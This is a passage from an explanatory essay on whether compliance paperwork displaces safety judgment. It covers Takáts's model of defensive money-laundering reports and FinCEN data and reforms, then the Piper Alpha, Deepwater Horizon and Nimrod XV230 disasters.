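chance of laundering × chance that the agency uncovers it × fine > cost of a report.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal will be alarming for 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and, by mistake, for 90 of the 900 honest ones. A transaction with an alarming signal therefore has a 50% chance of being laundering. Of the other 820 transactions, 10 are laundering, or about 1.2%.

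If the fine is very low, the bank examines nothing. At a moderate fine, it examines transactions and reports the alarming ones, so the agency knows where to look. At a very high fine, even a 1.2% chance of laundering is too dangerous to leave unreported, so the bank reports everything. The agency then knows no more than if the bank had reported nothing, and it prosecutes no more laundering, although the bank has paid for all the checking and filing. Takáts calls this rise and fall in prosecutions an "information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate increases.

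His simplest remedy is to lower the fines. He also suggests a "safe harbor", in which supervisors promise not to fine a bank for some period if it reports well. His third proposal is to charge banks a fee for each report, because every weak report makes the others less informative and the bank that files it does not bear that harm.

Charging the bank a fee for each report can make it selective when no fine would. Suppose that, in the same example, examining a transaction costs the bank 100, a report costs another 100, and the agency uncovers 2% of unreported laundering. Any fine between about 66,000 and 410,000 then leads the bank to examine transactions and report only the alarming ones. If new software cuts the cost of a report to 10, the bank won't examine anything until the fine reaches 55,000, and at that level it would rather report every transaction than choose among them. A fee of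 90 per report brings the cost back to 100 and restores the original range of fines. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, because the fee only has to make each extra report cost the bank something.

Takáts also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. A government that fears terrorism will investigate unreported transactions harder, which already makes failing to report riskier for a bank, and a higher fine may then push the bank into reporting everything. He thought product warnings and auditors' disclosures could have the same problem. Presumably, the reports that AI developers must file about safety incidents could too.

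### A bank with a thousand transactions

Another invented example shows how much useful information a high fine can destroy. A bank has 1,000 transactions. Ten have a 50% chance of being laundering, 90 have a 5% chance and 900 have a 0.5% chance. A report costs the bank 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that unreported laundering is always discovered. The agency can investigate 20 reports and cannot rank them.

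| Fine for unreported laundering | Reports filed | Laundering among them, on average | Share the agency can investigate | Laundering found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | All | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.5 | 20% | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 14 | 2% | About 0.3 |

At a fine of 1,000, leaving a 5% transaction unreported costs the bank 50 on average, which is less than the cost of reporting it. At 10,000, the average cost rises to 500, so the bank reports the transaction. At 100,000, leaving even a 0.5% transaction unreported costs 500 on average, so the bank reports those too. With a fine below 200, it would report nothing. If the fine were 100,000, a fee of 5,000 per report would bring the bank back to filing only its ten strongest reports.

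The result depends on the agency being unable to rank the reports. If it could rank all 1,000, it would investigate the ten strongest and ten of the next group, and find 5.5 cases on average, slightly more than it finds at the lowest fine. The extra reports would then cost the bank money but would not hide the useful ones. The form could ask how strongly the bank suspects a crime, but a bank that fears a fine has a reason to mark every report urgent.

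### Fines, reports and prosecutions after 1996

Takáts compared these predictions with American figures from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution for laundering offenses rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined.

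The model predicts this, but other explanations also fit. Prosecutions peaked two years before the Patriot Act of 2001 strengthened the rules and three years before FinCEN began fining banks over SARs. After the September 11 attacks, federal investigators also had other priorities. Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so his count would miss a SAR that helped convict a drug trafficker of trafficking. He also had to assume, based on rough estimates, that the amount of laundering stayed about the same. He calls the evidence scattered and offers his remedies as suggestions for debate.

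More direct evidence of defensive filing comes from FinCEN, which complained in 2005 that financial institutions were becoming convinced that the way to avoid scrutiny was to file more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". It warned that investigators would suffer if this continued.

### How much of the reporting investigators use

Filings have continued to rise. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other firms filed 4.8 million SARs that year, about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. The SAR total includes reports from casinos, money transmitters and others, so it is not comparable with the bank figures that Takáts used.

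According to the same review, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, found at least one SAR, cash report or similar filing on the main subject in 88.6% of the cases they opened. Officials across government searched the data more than 63 million times. Of about 1,400 users who answered a survey, 91% said the data revealed something they had not known, although FinCEN cautions that the response rate was low and that it did not check whether respondents were typical.

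These figures show how many investigations involve a SAR, but not what share of SARs are useful. If a thousand cases each used one helpful SAR, every case would benefit, but more than 99.9% of the year's 4.8 million SARs would have contributed nothing to them. In fiscal 2025, five FBI programs, including those for financial crime, drugs and terrorism, matched about 20,000 SARs to the subjects of their investigations, or roughly 0.4% of the year's SARs. The share that anyone uses must be higher, since hundreds of other agencies can search the reports and may do so years later.

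Convictions are also a poor guide. American authorities convicted 6,441 people of laundering under the main federal laws between 2021 and 2025, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026), which summarizes an evaluation by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. That is more than 3,000 SARs for every conviction, but many SARs concern fraud or other crimes that prosecutors charge under different laws, and one conviction may rest on dozens of reports.

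Outside assessments are mixed. Gao and colleagues quote a 2017 report for a British think tank, which found that suspicious activity reports were increasing in all major financial markets while their estimated effect on crime remained low. FATF rated the American system highly on nine of eleven measures of effectiveness in December 2026. Treasury's inspector general found several deficiencies in how FinCEN manages the data, according to Orrick's *Treasury’s OIG reports on FinCEN BSA data management compliance* (2026). That audit examined how FinCEN gives other agencies bulk access to the reports, not the quality of the reports.

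### Banks that report too little

Takáts assumes that banks report honestly, but Gao and colleagues point out that banks also earn money from criminals. In their model, a strict reporting policy lowers a bank's risk of a penalty but drives away criminal customers. A bank that makes little from its ordinary business has more reason to relax its policy. This attracts launderers, and the bank may then file more reports than a strict bank, even though it lets a larger share of suspicious transactions through, because it handles so many more of them.

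The researchers compared changes in SAR numbers across American counties. Counties in which fewer banks competed for deposits had fewer SARs. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration was associated with roughly 11% to 16% fewer SARs. More profitable banks and banks with more capital also filed fewer reports. These patterns could arise because places with little crime have healthier banks, so the researchers looked at banks that received a windfall from shale gas production in another state. SARs fell in the counties where those banks had branches, although the gas had nothing to do with crime there. The results also held after the researchers accounted for SARs from casinos and money transmitters in the same county.

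This is good evidence that pressure for profit affects reporting. It is weaker evidence that the pressured banks report too little, because nobody can count the suspicious transactions a bank did not report, so Gao and colleagues had to use a statistical model to infer how strict each bank was.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether banks file extra reports to "hedge" against fines. If they did, the researchers reasoned, the number of SARs should not predict which banks later get into trouble. Banks with more SARs were more likely to face penalties for laundering violations, which counts against defensive filing as the main reason some banks file more than others. But defensive filing could produce the same pattern, because a bank that knows its controls are weak, or is already on bad terms with its examiners, has the strongest motive to file defensively and is also likely to be penalized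 later. Comparing banks would also miss a fear they all share, because that fear would raise filings at every bank. Takáts may therefore be right about the national trend while Gao and colleagues are right about the differences between banks.

Recent penalties fit the account in which banks report too little. TD Bank processed more than $400 million linked to a laundering network without promptly reporting the suspicious activity, and paid about $3.1 billion in criminal and civil penalties. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, its largest penalty against a securities broker, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). UBS had already paid $14.5 million in an earlier case. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) adds that UBS had to review past transactions and have its program independently assessed.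 In the terms used for the Titanic and the 737 MAX, these look like cases of people ignoring a rule. Lower fines would hardly have helped, though a cautious analyst at another bank who reads about the $3.1 billion penalty may decide to file a report on the restaurant after all.

### What an old report is worth

In Takáts's model, the agency either follows up a report at once or never does. Real investigators can also search old reports, so a report about one victim's transfer may become useful later, when other banks report transfers to the same account. In September 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of digital-asset scams based on 33,904 reports filed over more than two years. It identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity.

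Investigators on big cases can get through many reports. Law enforcement agencies reviewed an average of more than 400 reports per case (16,172 in total) for the 37 successful prosecutions they nominated for FinCEN's awards in fiscal 2025. For another operation, FinCEN used computers to analyze more than a million cash reports and about 87,000 SARs, according to Mondaq's *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus On Escalating AML Enforcement*. The agency can therefore sort reports to some extent, which the worked example ruled out. But FinCEN chose which successes to publicize, and they do not show how often a useful report went unnoticed.

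The harm weak reports do probably depends on how investigators use the collection. A detective who already has a name can find every SAR that mentions it, and irrelevant reports about other people won't slow her down much. An agency looking for launderers nobody suspects yet has to decide which reports deserve attention, and weak reports make that harder. The IRS figures suggest that looking up known names is more common. A report from a financial firm, usually a SAR, existed in 88.6% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% began with one.

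Storing weak reports also harms honest customers, whose financial details end up in a government database. Takáts mentions a false report about Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

### FinCEN's proposal to replace "check-the-box" programs

Every American bank must have a program against money laundering, with internal controls, a compliance officer, training and independent testing. In 2020 FinCEN asked how to make these programs more effective. Respondents complained that it was hard to set priorities when examiners' expectations were unclear or inconsistent. FinCEN proposed new rules in 2024, then abandoned them and started again in April 2026 with *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs*.

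The new proposal would let banks move staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. FinCEN said this would move programs away from being a purely "check-the-box" exercise. Examiners would ask whether the bank has designed a sound program and whether it carries the program out "in all material respects". Once a bank has a properly designed program, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* gives examples of serious failures, such as repeatedly neglecting controls for lack of resources or leaving a major risk out of the bank's risk assessment. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

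For the analyst with the restaurant, the proposal would work rather like a cut in fines. If her bank has a sound program, an examiner who disagrees with one closed alert would have less power to punish the bank. But she would still have the same duty to report suspicious activity, and the bank would still pay nothing for a needless report. The proposal also concerns bank supervisors, whereas part of TD Bank's penalty was criminal. It would therefore somewhat weaken her reason to file defensively without giving her a strong reason to stop.

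In Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program*, lawyers called the proposal a small but meaningful step, but they also objected that it leaves out changes to the SAR itself, better training for examiners and more openness from investigators about how they use reports. Congress asked for more feedback to banks when it passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act at the start of 2021. Without that feedback, an analyst who files 200 reports a year may never learn which of them helped anyone, so she can't get better at choosing what to report. The lawyers wanted FinCEN to judge the reform by whether reports become more targeted and help investigators disrupt crime.

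The proposal also depends on banks' honesty. According to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance*, it assumes that financial firms are "best positioned" to judge their own risks, and it aims to stop examiners and auditors from substituting their own views. That makes sense if banks report honestly, as they do in Takáts's model. But if Gao and colleagues are right, the banks under the most pressure for profit would use the extra freedom to relax their standards further, and examiners would have less power to stop them. Firms can also misjudge risks they know well, as the refinery managers at Texas City did when they judged the trailers safe.

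Carole House, a former White House official, gave a broader defense of financial records when she testified to a House subcommittee in May 2026. In *Carole House testifies to House Financial Services Committee*, she said the system is "not, at its core, a compliance structure" but the means by which the country traces drug money and recovers stolen funds. She argued that the same records support tax collection, sanctions and fraud cases, so destroying them would weaken all of these. She was open to lighter burdens, and thought better technology and clearer standards could achieve them while improving results.

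Three federal bank regulators issued proposals matching FinCEN's in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. But FinCEN does not appear to have adopted the rule. Morrison Foerster's review of the third quarter, dated October 26, lists the Federal Reserve's proposal and no final version, and on November 30 Legal 500 was still advising firms to distinguish binding requirements from proposed ones. As drafted, the rule would take effect twelve months after FinCEN issues the final version, so it could not change what banks must do before late 2027.

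FinCEN has made smaller changes in the meantime. Katten's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 FinCEN moved the date when certain investment advisers must start filing SARs from 2026 to 2028. In August 2026 it permanently exempted American companies from reporting their real owners to the government, although FATF had listed hidden ownership among its main concerns about the United States. If a bank can't find out who owns a company, it has a weaker signal about that company's payments, which in Takáts's model narrows the range of fines that work.

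In September, FinCEN and the bank regulators reminded banks that the law already lets them ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, as long as they do not reveal that a SAR exists. An analyst who had thought she could not ask may now call the restaurant's owner and learn that he catered two weddings that week.

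## Whether offshore oil disasters came from too much paperwork or too few rules

On an offshore platform, workers take some equipment apart for repair while the equipment beside it keeps running, so everyone has to know which pipes are open. On July 6, 1988, the night crew of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, did not know that a pump they wanted to start was missing a valve. The explosion and fires that followed killed 167 men, including two rescuers.

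### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

Platforms control repairs with a *permit to work*, a signed form that describes a job and warns other crews not to interfere with it. During the day shift, workers had removed the pump's relief valve for testing and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. A general overhaul of the same pump was due but had not begun. Each job had its own permit, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018).

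At the shift change, the crews discussed the pump but not its valve, and nobody had recorded the valve work in the control room or maintenance logs, according to *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a bulletin from CCPS, an American center for chemical process safety. When the night crew tried to start the pump, condensate, a light flammable liquid, leaked past the plate and caught fire.

In a 2018 speech, Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recalled finding that people were operating the permit system "routinely in a casual and unsafe manner". Permits lacked signatures and other important information. Workers often kept them in their pockets, against the written procedure, according to *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The Oil & Gas Journal reported in 1990 that the platform's operator, Occidental,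 had also failed to train people properly in the system.

People therefore ignored an existing rule on permits, but Occidental had no set procedure for the handover. Nine months earlier a rigger had died in an accident partly caused by poor information from the day shift. The company's inquiry into his death did not examine how well the maintenance crews handed over their work.

The paperwork itself may have done some harm. Someone who knew only about the overhaul, which had not started, would have had good reason to think the pump was intact. But a properly run permit system would have linked the two jobs, so this supports improving permits rather than reducing their number.

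The leak need not have destroyed the platform. Most of the destruction came after large gas pipelines running through it burst, and three reports between 1986 and 1988 had warned management about the fires this could cause. Managers did not believe it would happen, and they rejected fireproofing and underwater shut-off valves as impractical. Cullen called their approach "dangerously superficial" because they had relied on opinion without systematically assessing the hazard. The managers judged the danger poorly, but nobody seems to have cited completed paperwork as a reason to dismiss the warnings.

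Workers had a reason to keep quiet that was unrelated to compliance. Those who raised safety problems were often labeled "not required back", according to a critique in The Independent five years after the disaster.

### Why Cullen wanted safety cases

Before Piper Alpha, British regulators applied one rigid set of rules to every installation and enforced it by inspection. In 1990, Cullen recommended requiring each operator to identify the hazards on its own platform and submit a safety case to the authorities showing how it would control them, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991).

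Cullen did not recommend immediately requiring every operator to install underwater shut-off valves, even though burst pipelines had fed the fire. Instead, operators would have to demonstrate in their safety cases that they had dealt adequately with the danger from pipelines, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard's *Offshore installations*. Cullen also thought it neither necessary nor practicable to impose one standard permit system on the whole industry.

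A platform with a different layout might need protection that a rule requiring valves would not provide. But the managers of Piper Alpha had considered the valves and reasoned their way to rejecting them, and a safety case allows an operator to do the same in more detail. Hopkins wants highly expert regulators for this reason.

Detailed rules remained for a time. Barrell (1992) described a program to replace existing offshore law with regulations that set goals, while Mansfield (1992) expected the new regulations to supplement the old ones. Parliament also passed a law in 1992 to protect offshore workers from victimization over safety, a problem that hazard analysis could not fix.

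### A failed test on the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, where another rig would later start production. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed the drilling crew, and Halliburton had pumped cement to the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out. The cement failed and the well blew out, killing 11 people.

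The fullest account of that day's decisions is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama appointed. Heavy drilling mud had been holding the oil and gas down. The crew planned to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, so they first had to find out whether the cement would hold the oil and gas back without that weight.

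The crew used a negative pressure test. They lower the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside it, let fluid drain off until the gauge reads zero, then close the valve and wait. The gauge stays at zero if the cement is sound, but the pressure climbs if something is leaking in.

The crew bled off the pressure in the drill pipe three times, and it rose again each time, finally reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. They then repeated the test on a narrower pipe called the kill line and saw no pressure or flow for 30 minutes. Both pipes led into the same well, so their gauges should have agreed, but the drill pipe still read 1,400.

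According to BP's witnesses, Jason Anderson, a senior Transocean crew member, blamed the pressure in the pipe on a "bladder effect" that he said he had seen many times, in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal in the well pressed on the seal and raised the pressure below. Anderson died in the explosion and could not give his own account. Every expert the Chief Counsel's team consulted said that no such effect exists. Even if it did, draining the pipe would have removed the pressure. BP's two supervisors on the rig accepted the explanation. At about 8 p.m. the crew went on to replace the mud, and the well blew out within two hours.

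No federal regulation required the test. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for it, and the final written instruction to the crew was simply to conduct it. In a passage quoted by the maritime news site gCaptain, BP's own investigators later acknowledged that the company's guidelines gave no expected fluid volumes or "success/failure criteria". One of the supervisors, Robert Kaluza, told BP that they had never discussed what to do if the test failed.

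Lack of time does not explain the mistake, because the crew spent about five hours preparing, running and discussing the test. The other supervisor, Donald Vidrine, said he kept asking about the 1,400 reading for so long that the crew found it funny. They could have phoned BP's engineers in Houston for help interpreting the result, but apparently did not.

### How other rules affected the test

No rules governed the test itself, but two other requirements affected how the crew carried it out. The first concerned hazardous waste. Crews pump a buffer fluid, called a spacer, between the mud and the seawater. BP had leftover fluid on board, designed to plug cracks in rock, that it would normally have had to ship ashore and dispose of as hazardous waste. An exemption allowed BP to dump the fluid at sea once it had passed through the well, so BP used it as a spacer and pumped 454 barrels, more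 than twice the usual amount.

The Chief Counsel's team found no evidence that anyone had ever used or tested such a spacer. A contractor had warned BP that it might congeal in small openings, but BP did not analyze the risk. Some of the spacer may have clogged the kill line, which would explain why the gauge on that line read zero. A closed valve, leftover mud or frozen gas could also explain the reading.

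The second requirement came from BP's drilling permit, in which BP had told the regulator it would run the test on the kill line. Vidrine reportedly insisted on the second test for this reason. If the line was blocked, following the permit produced the reading that reassured everyone. The investigators doubted that the permit was his only motive, because the crew had run the first test without regard to it and BP had knowingly departed from it in another way. They thought the first result also worried him.

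### What the regulator checked

The Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator, had one engineer in its New Orleans office to review several hundred drilling permits a year. Its rules required BP to set a cement plug no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed before leaving the well. BP asked to set the plug 3,000 feet below it, which meant replacing much more of the drilling mud with seawater. The regulator agreed in less than 90 minutes. The official responsible later admitted that he had no training in the equipment for which BP wanted the deeper plug.

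Some MMS staff noticed risks in the well's design but did not ask BP to change it. They told the Chief Counsel's team that their job was to check compliance with specific requirements. One said he might be held responsible if he recommended for or against a design and it went wrong. This is the clearest example of defensive compliance in either disaster, although the investigators did not find that his advice would have prevented the blowout.

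Inspectors visiting rigs used a checklist they considered comprehensive. It omitted a rule requiring companies to dismantle and inspect the blowout preventer every three to five years. The preventer is a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well in an emergency. Major parts of the Deepwater Horizon's preventer had last been certified in 2000. MMS inspectors did not mention the lapse when they inspected the rig on April 1, 2010, less than three weeks before the disaster. BP and the rig's crew already knew the certification was out of date.

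BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf described walruses, sea lions and sea otters, none of which live there, because BP had copied material from government websites without checking whether it applied. The plan also named a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier. Several other oil companies had submitted nearly identical plans, and the regulator had approved them. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes commission staff findings that when the well blew out, BP had no tested way to stop the flow except to drill a second well, which takes months.

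### Counting slips and falls

BP measured safety mostly by counting injuries. For John Guide, who oversaw the well from Houston, the top performance indicator in 2009 was safety, measured by recordable injuries. The standards for supervisors on the rig emphasized injuries and safety meetings. BP had no comparable way to track whether a change to a well's design or procedures made a blowout more likely.

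Injury counts are useful for judging handrails and lifting practices, but they reveal little about blowouts, which have different causes and are much rarer. If each well has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blowing out and a rig drills five wells a year, the rig would go 200 years between blowouts on average. If a bad decision doubled the risk, a manager could work there for an entire career without seeing any difference in the number of blowouts or injuries.

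BP had already received this warning in 2007, when an independent panel investigating its refineries after the Texas City explosion found that the company had mistaken a falling injury rate for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

The Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work, and BP and Transocean executives were visiting on the day of the blowout partly to congratulate the crew. They entered the drilling cabin during the test, and one of them, Daun Winslow of Transocean, saw that the crew was confused and asked two senior managers to stay and help. Hopkins argued in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) that the visitors missed a chance to prevent the disaster because they concentrated on hazards such as slips and falls and did not ask how the crew was controlling the well.

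### Too much paperwork or too few rules

The findings about the Deepwater Horizon do not all support the same explanation.

| Finding | Closest explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test had no written pass mark | There was no rule | The pressure reading was clear enough without one |
| The regulator allowed a deeper cement plug | Officials waived a rule | Additional plugs could have made the deeper position safer |
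| The blowout preventer was overdue for inspection | The companies ignored a rule, and the checklist omitted it | Oil and gas had already passed the preventer when the crew activated it |
| BP used leftover fluid to avoid disposal requirements | A rule about waste displaced judgment about the well | BP also saved money, and the fluid may not have blocked the kill line |
| MMS staff kept design concerns to themselves | Checking compliance displaced judgment | Nobody has shown that speaking up would have changed the outcome |
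| The spill plan described the wrong animals | BP met the requirement in form only | A better plan would not have prevented the explosion |

Bad luck explains little here, because all the companies now agree that the test showed a leak.

Investigators who blame a culture of compliance can point to the last three rows and to the injury statistics. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group's *Final Report on the Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) blamed a "trip-and-fall compliance mentality" that drew attention away from the larger danger. This is quite a good description of what BP rewarded, but it explains the test less well, because the people in the drilling cabin were paying attention to the right hazard and reached the wrong conclusion about it.

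Hopkins put more weight on the lack of clear rules for major hazards. If BP had written down that any pressure rise in the drill pipe meant failure, the supervisors would have had to stop even if they found Anderson's theory convincing. The waived plug limit also fits his argument, much like the trailers at Texas City.

BP's internal reviews also support Hopkins. The company required experts from outside the well team to review a well's plan before drilling, but left most later decisions to the team. Almost every decision that the Chief Counsel's team linked to the blowout came at this later stage. BP changed its procedure for leaving the well at least four times in the last nine days, without any formal risk assessment. When an engineer emailed his colleagues to ask whether anyone objected to setting the plug in seawater, the reply was, "Seems ok to me." BP's register of the well's risks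 covered only their effects on time and cost.

The missing procedure was only part of the problem. Transocean trained its crews to notice oil and gas entering a well during drilling, and the test showed the same signs. Other BP supervisors routinely calculated what pressures to expect, though no rule required it. A crew that wanted to finish might also have found a reason to disregard a written pass mark, as the crew on Piper Alpha did with the permit procedure.

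Money is another explanation, and it does not depend on either view of rules. The rig cost BP about $533,000 a day, and the well was at least 38 days behind schedule. The Chief Counsel's team listed nine decisions as increasing the risk. Seven of them saved time, and whether the other two did was unclear. Almost all employees denied feeling unusual pressure to hurry, but the investigators thought it reasonable to infer that the delays had influenced them, perhaps unconsciously.

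The evidence favors Hopkins on what caused the blowout and the critics of compliance on why so few people outside the rig could have stopped it. Neither disaster shows that safety paperwork took up time the crews needed to deal with the hazard. The Chief Counsel's team wanted a written test procedure with criteria for passing, but warned that more inspectors, rules and manuals would not be enough. It thought regulators would always be behind if they responded to every accident with a new prohibition.

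### What changed, and whether it worked

American regulators began requiring negative pressure tests and also made operators submit their test procedures and criteria for passing before drilling. The new rules did not specify how to run the test, so engineers still use judgment to choose the criteria, but they do so before a rig costing half a million dollars a day is waiting for the result.

In October 2010 the government also required offshore operators to have a safety and environmental management system, with written procedures for analyzing hazards and managing changes. In 2013 it added independent audits and gave all workers the authority to stop dangerous work. It issued detailed rules on well control in 2016, loosened some of them in 2019, and tightened several again in 2023.

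The management system rule is the easiest of these to satisfy on paper. In 2010, BP had a procedure for managing changes, but it did not cover changes to the procedure for leaving a well. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had authority to stop work, but nobody used it to challenge the test. An auditor who checked only that both policies existed would have found nothing wrong.

Britain kept its safety cases, and Norway also makes companies responsible for showing that they control their risks. Norway's regulator publishes yearly counts of events that could lead to a disaster, such as gas leaks and loss of well control. These counts are better indicators of disaster risk than injury counts because they measure the hazard itself, and the events happen often enough to count.

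It is hard to tell how much safety cases have reduced accidents, because disasters are too rare to compare directly and a single one can dominate the record. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an early academic critique, found that major disasters had pushed up the North Sea's fatality statistics. It called the safety case regulations a major step in the right direction but identified gaps, including difficulties with estimating risk numerically. HSE drew on five studies for *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), but three years was too short to show whether the regulations prevented rare disasters.

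Leaks are more informative, and regulators' counts of large leaks have fallen in British and Norwegian waters since the late 1990s. But Britain began collecting leak reports systematically only in 1992, as the safety case rules came in, so there is no good record of leaks under the old system. Companies also replaced equipment and ran campaigns against leaks in the following years. Safety cases may have prompted some of that work, but the totals do not show how much of the decline they caused.

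## Whether aircraft maintenance records protect safety or stand in for it

The night crew on Piper Alpha did not know a valve was missing because nobody told them at the shift change, although a permit covered the work on it. Aircraft mechanics must guard against the same mistake every day. One shift opens a panel and another closes it, and the pilots who take off the next morning can't see behind it. They all depend on signed records to know what the others did.

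### What a signature certifies

Under American rules, a mechanic who finishes a job must describe the work in the aircraft's records, date the entry and sign it. The signature approves the aircraft for return to service only for that work. A mechanic who signs for a new fuel pump is confirming that he fitted it properly, not that the pipe beside it is sound or was designed to run a safe distance from heat.

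Maintenance records protect safety because people act on them. If a line is unsigned, the next shift can see that the job is unfinished. For the most critical jobs, U.S. airlines must have a second person inspect the work, and the inspector learns from the record what to inspect. Signing also makes the mechanic answerable for the work, which gives him a reason to look again before he signs. None of this helps if he signs for something he hasn't checked.

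### The hot duct on Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 took on fuel from a tanker over Afghanistan. The crew soon received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from further back. Within a minute the cabin lost pressure, and a camera operator then reported flames behind the right-hand engines. The pilots turned toward Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). All 14 people aboard died.

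The fire began in a "dry bay", a compartment next to a fuel tank. A duct that could reach 400 degrees ran through the bay, carrying hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. An account published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers explains that the bay also contained a tangle of fuel pipes with many couplings that could leak, and that fuel could pool at the bottom.

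The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969 and later made the danger worse twice. In about 1979 they added a cooling system that drew on the duct, so the duct was hot during ordinary flight and not just when an engine was starting. In about 1989 they added permanent equipment for refueling in the air. If the crew overfilled one of the tanks, a valve released the excess fuel outside the aircraft, where it could run back along the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals close to the duct.

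An RAF board of inquiry thought the fuel had come from either such an overflow or a leaking coupling. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led a wider inquiry for the government, had new evidence and concluded that an overflow was more likely. If he was right, nothing on the aircraft had broken, and every signature in its maintenance records could have been true. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that mechanics had maintained XV230 correctly and the crew had flown it correctly.

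### A safety case that its reviewers had not read

The Nimrod's safety case should have identified the danger. Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases, already familiar from the North Sea, compulsory for British military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's report, as quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. A second Nimrod safety case, which some accounts confuse with the first, cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

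Parts of the first safety case did not match the actual aircraft. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, the safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system in the affected area, which had neither. It said the duct was in use only when an engine was starting, an error that any member of the ground or air crew could have corrected. It also relied on insulation around the ducting, although some sections had none and elsewhere the insulation had gaps or was in poor condition.

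It also rated fuel leaks as "improbable", which meant one leaking coupling per million flying hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 10,000 hours a year would average one such leak a century. By 2006, the aircraft on operations were having about one a fortnight.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", with work still to do, and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was both. The executive summary of Haddon-Cave's report, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticizes BAE Systems for giving the impression at meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and for deliberately not disclosing how many hazards it had left open. It also criticizes the project team for signing off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ for signing off without having read any of them. The project team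 later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If everyone already assumes an aircraft is safe, analyzing its hazards becomes a matter of filling in forms. The Nimrod had leaked fuel since the 1970s. Pennington connects the assumption of safety to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which people see a fault so often without a disaster that they stop treating it as a warning.

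The safety case displaced some judgment. Haddon-Cave found that the handover meetings gave the project team and QinetiQ a false sense of security, and an engineer who believed that the bay had a fire suppression system would have had less reason to worry about a fire there. But people had believed the aircraft was safe long before the document existed. Without the new requirement, the Nimrod would presumably have kept flying with the same duct, and nobody would have been assigned to record H73. Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. On his account, the main failure was that people followed a sound rule superficially, which then displaced some judgment.

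### Haddon-Cave's twelve shortcomings

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he repeated his list of twelve shortcomings to nuclear engineers.

| Shortcoming | What he found |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic length | Long, repetitive documents, often padded to justify the invoice |
| Obscure language | Text that the people who needed it could not follow |
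| Wood for the trees | As much attention to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones |
| Archaeology | For older aircraft, little more than a compilation of decades-old design papers |
| Routine outsourcing | Consultants who might never have seen the type of aircraft |
| Lack of operator input | Little or no contribution from crews and mechanics |
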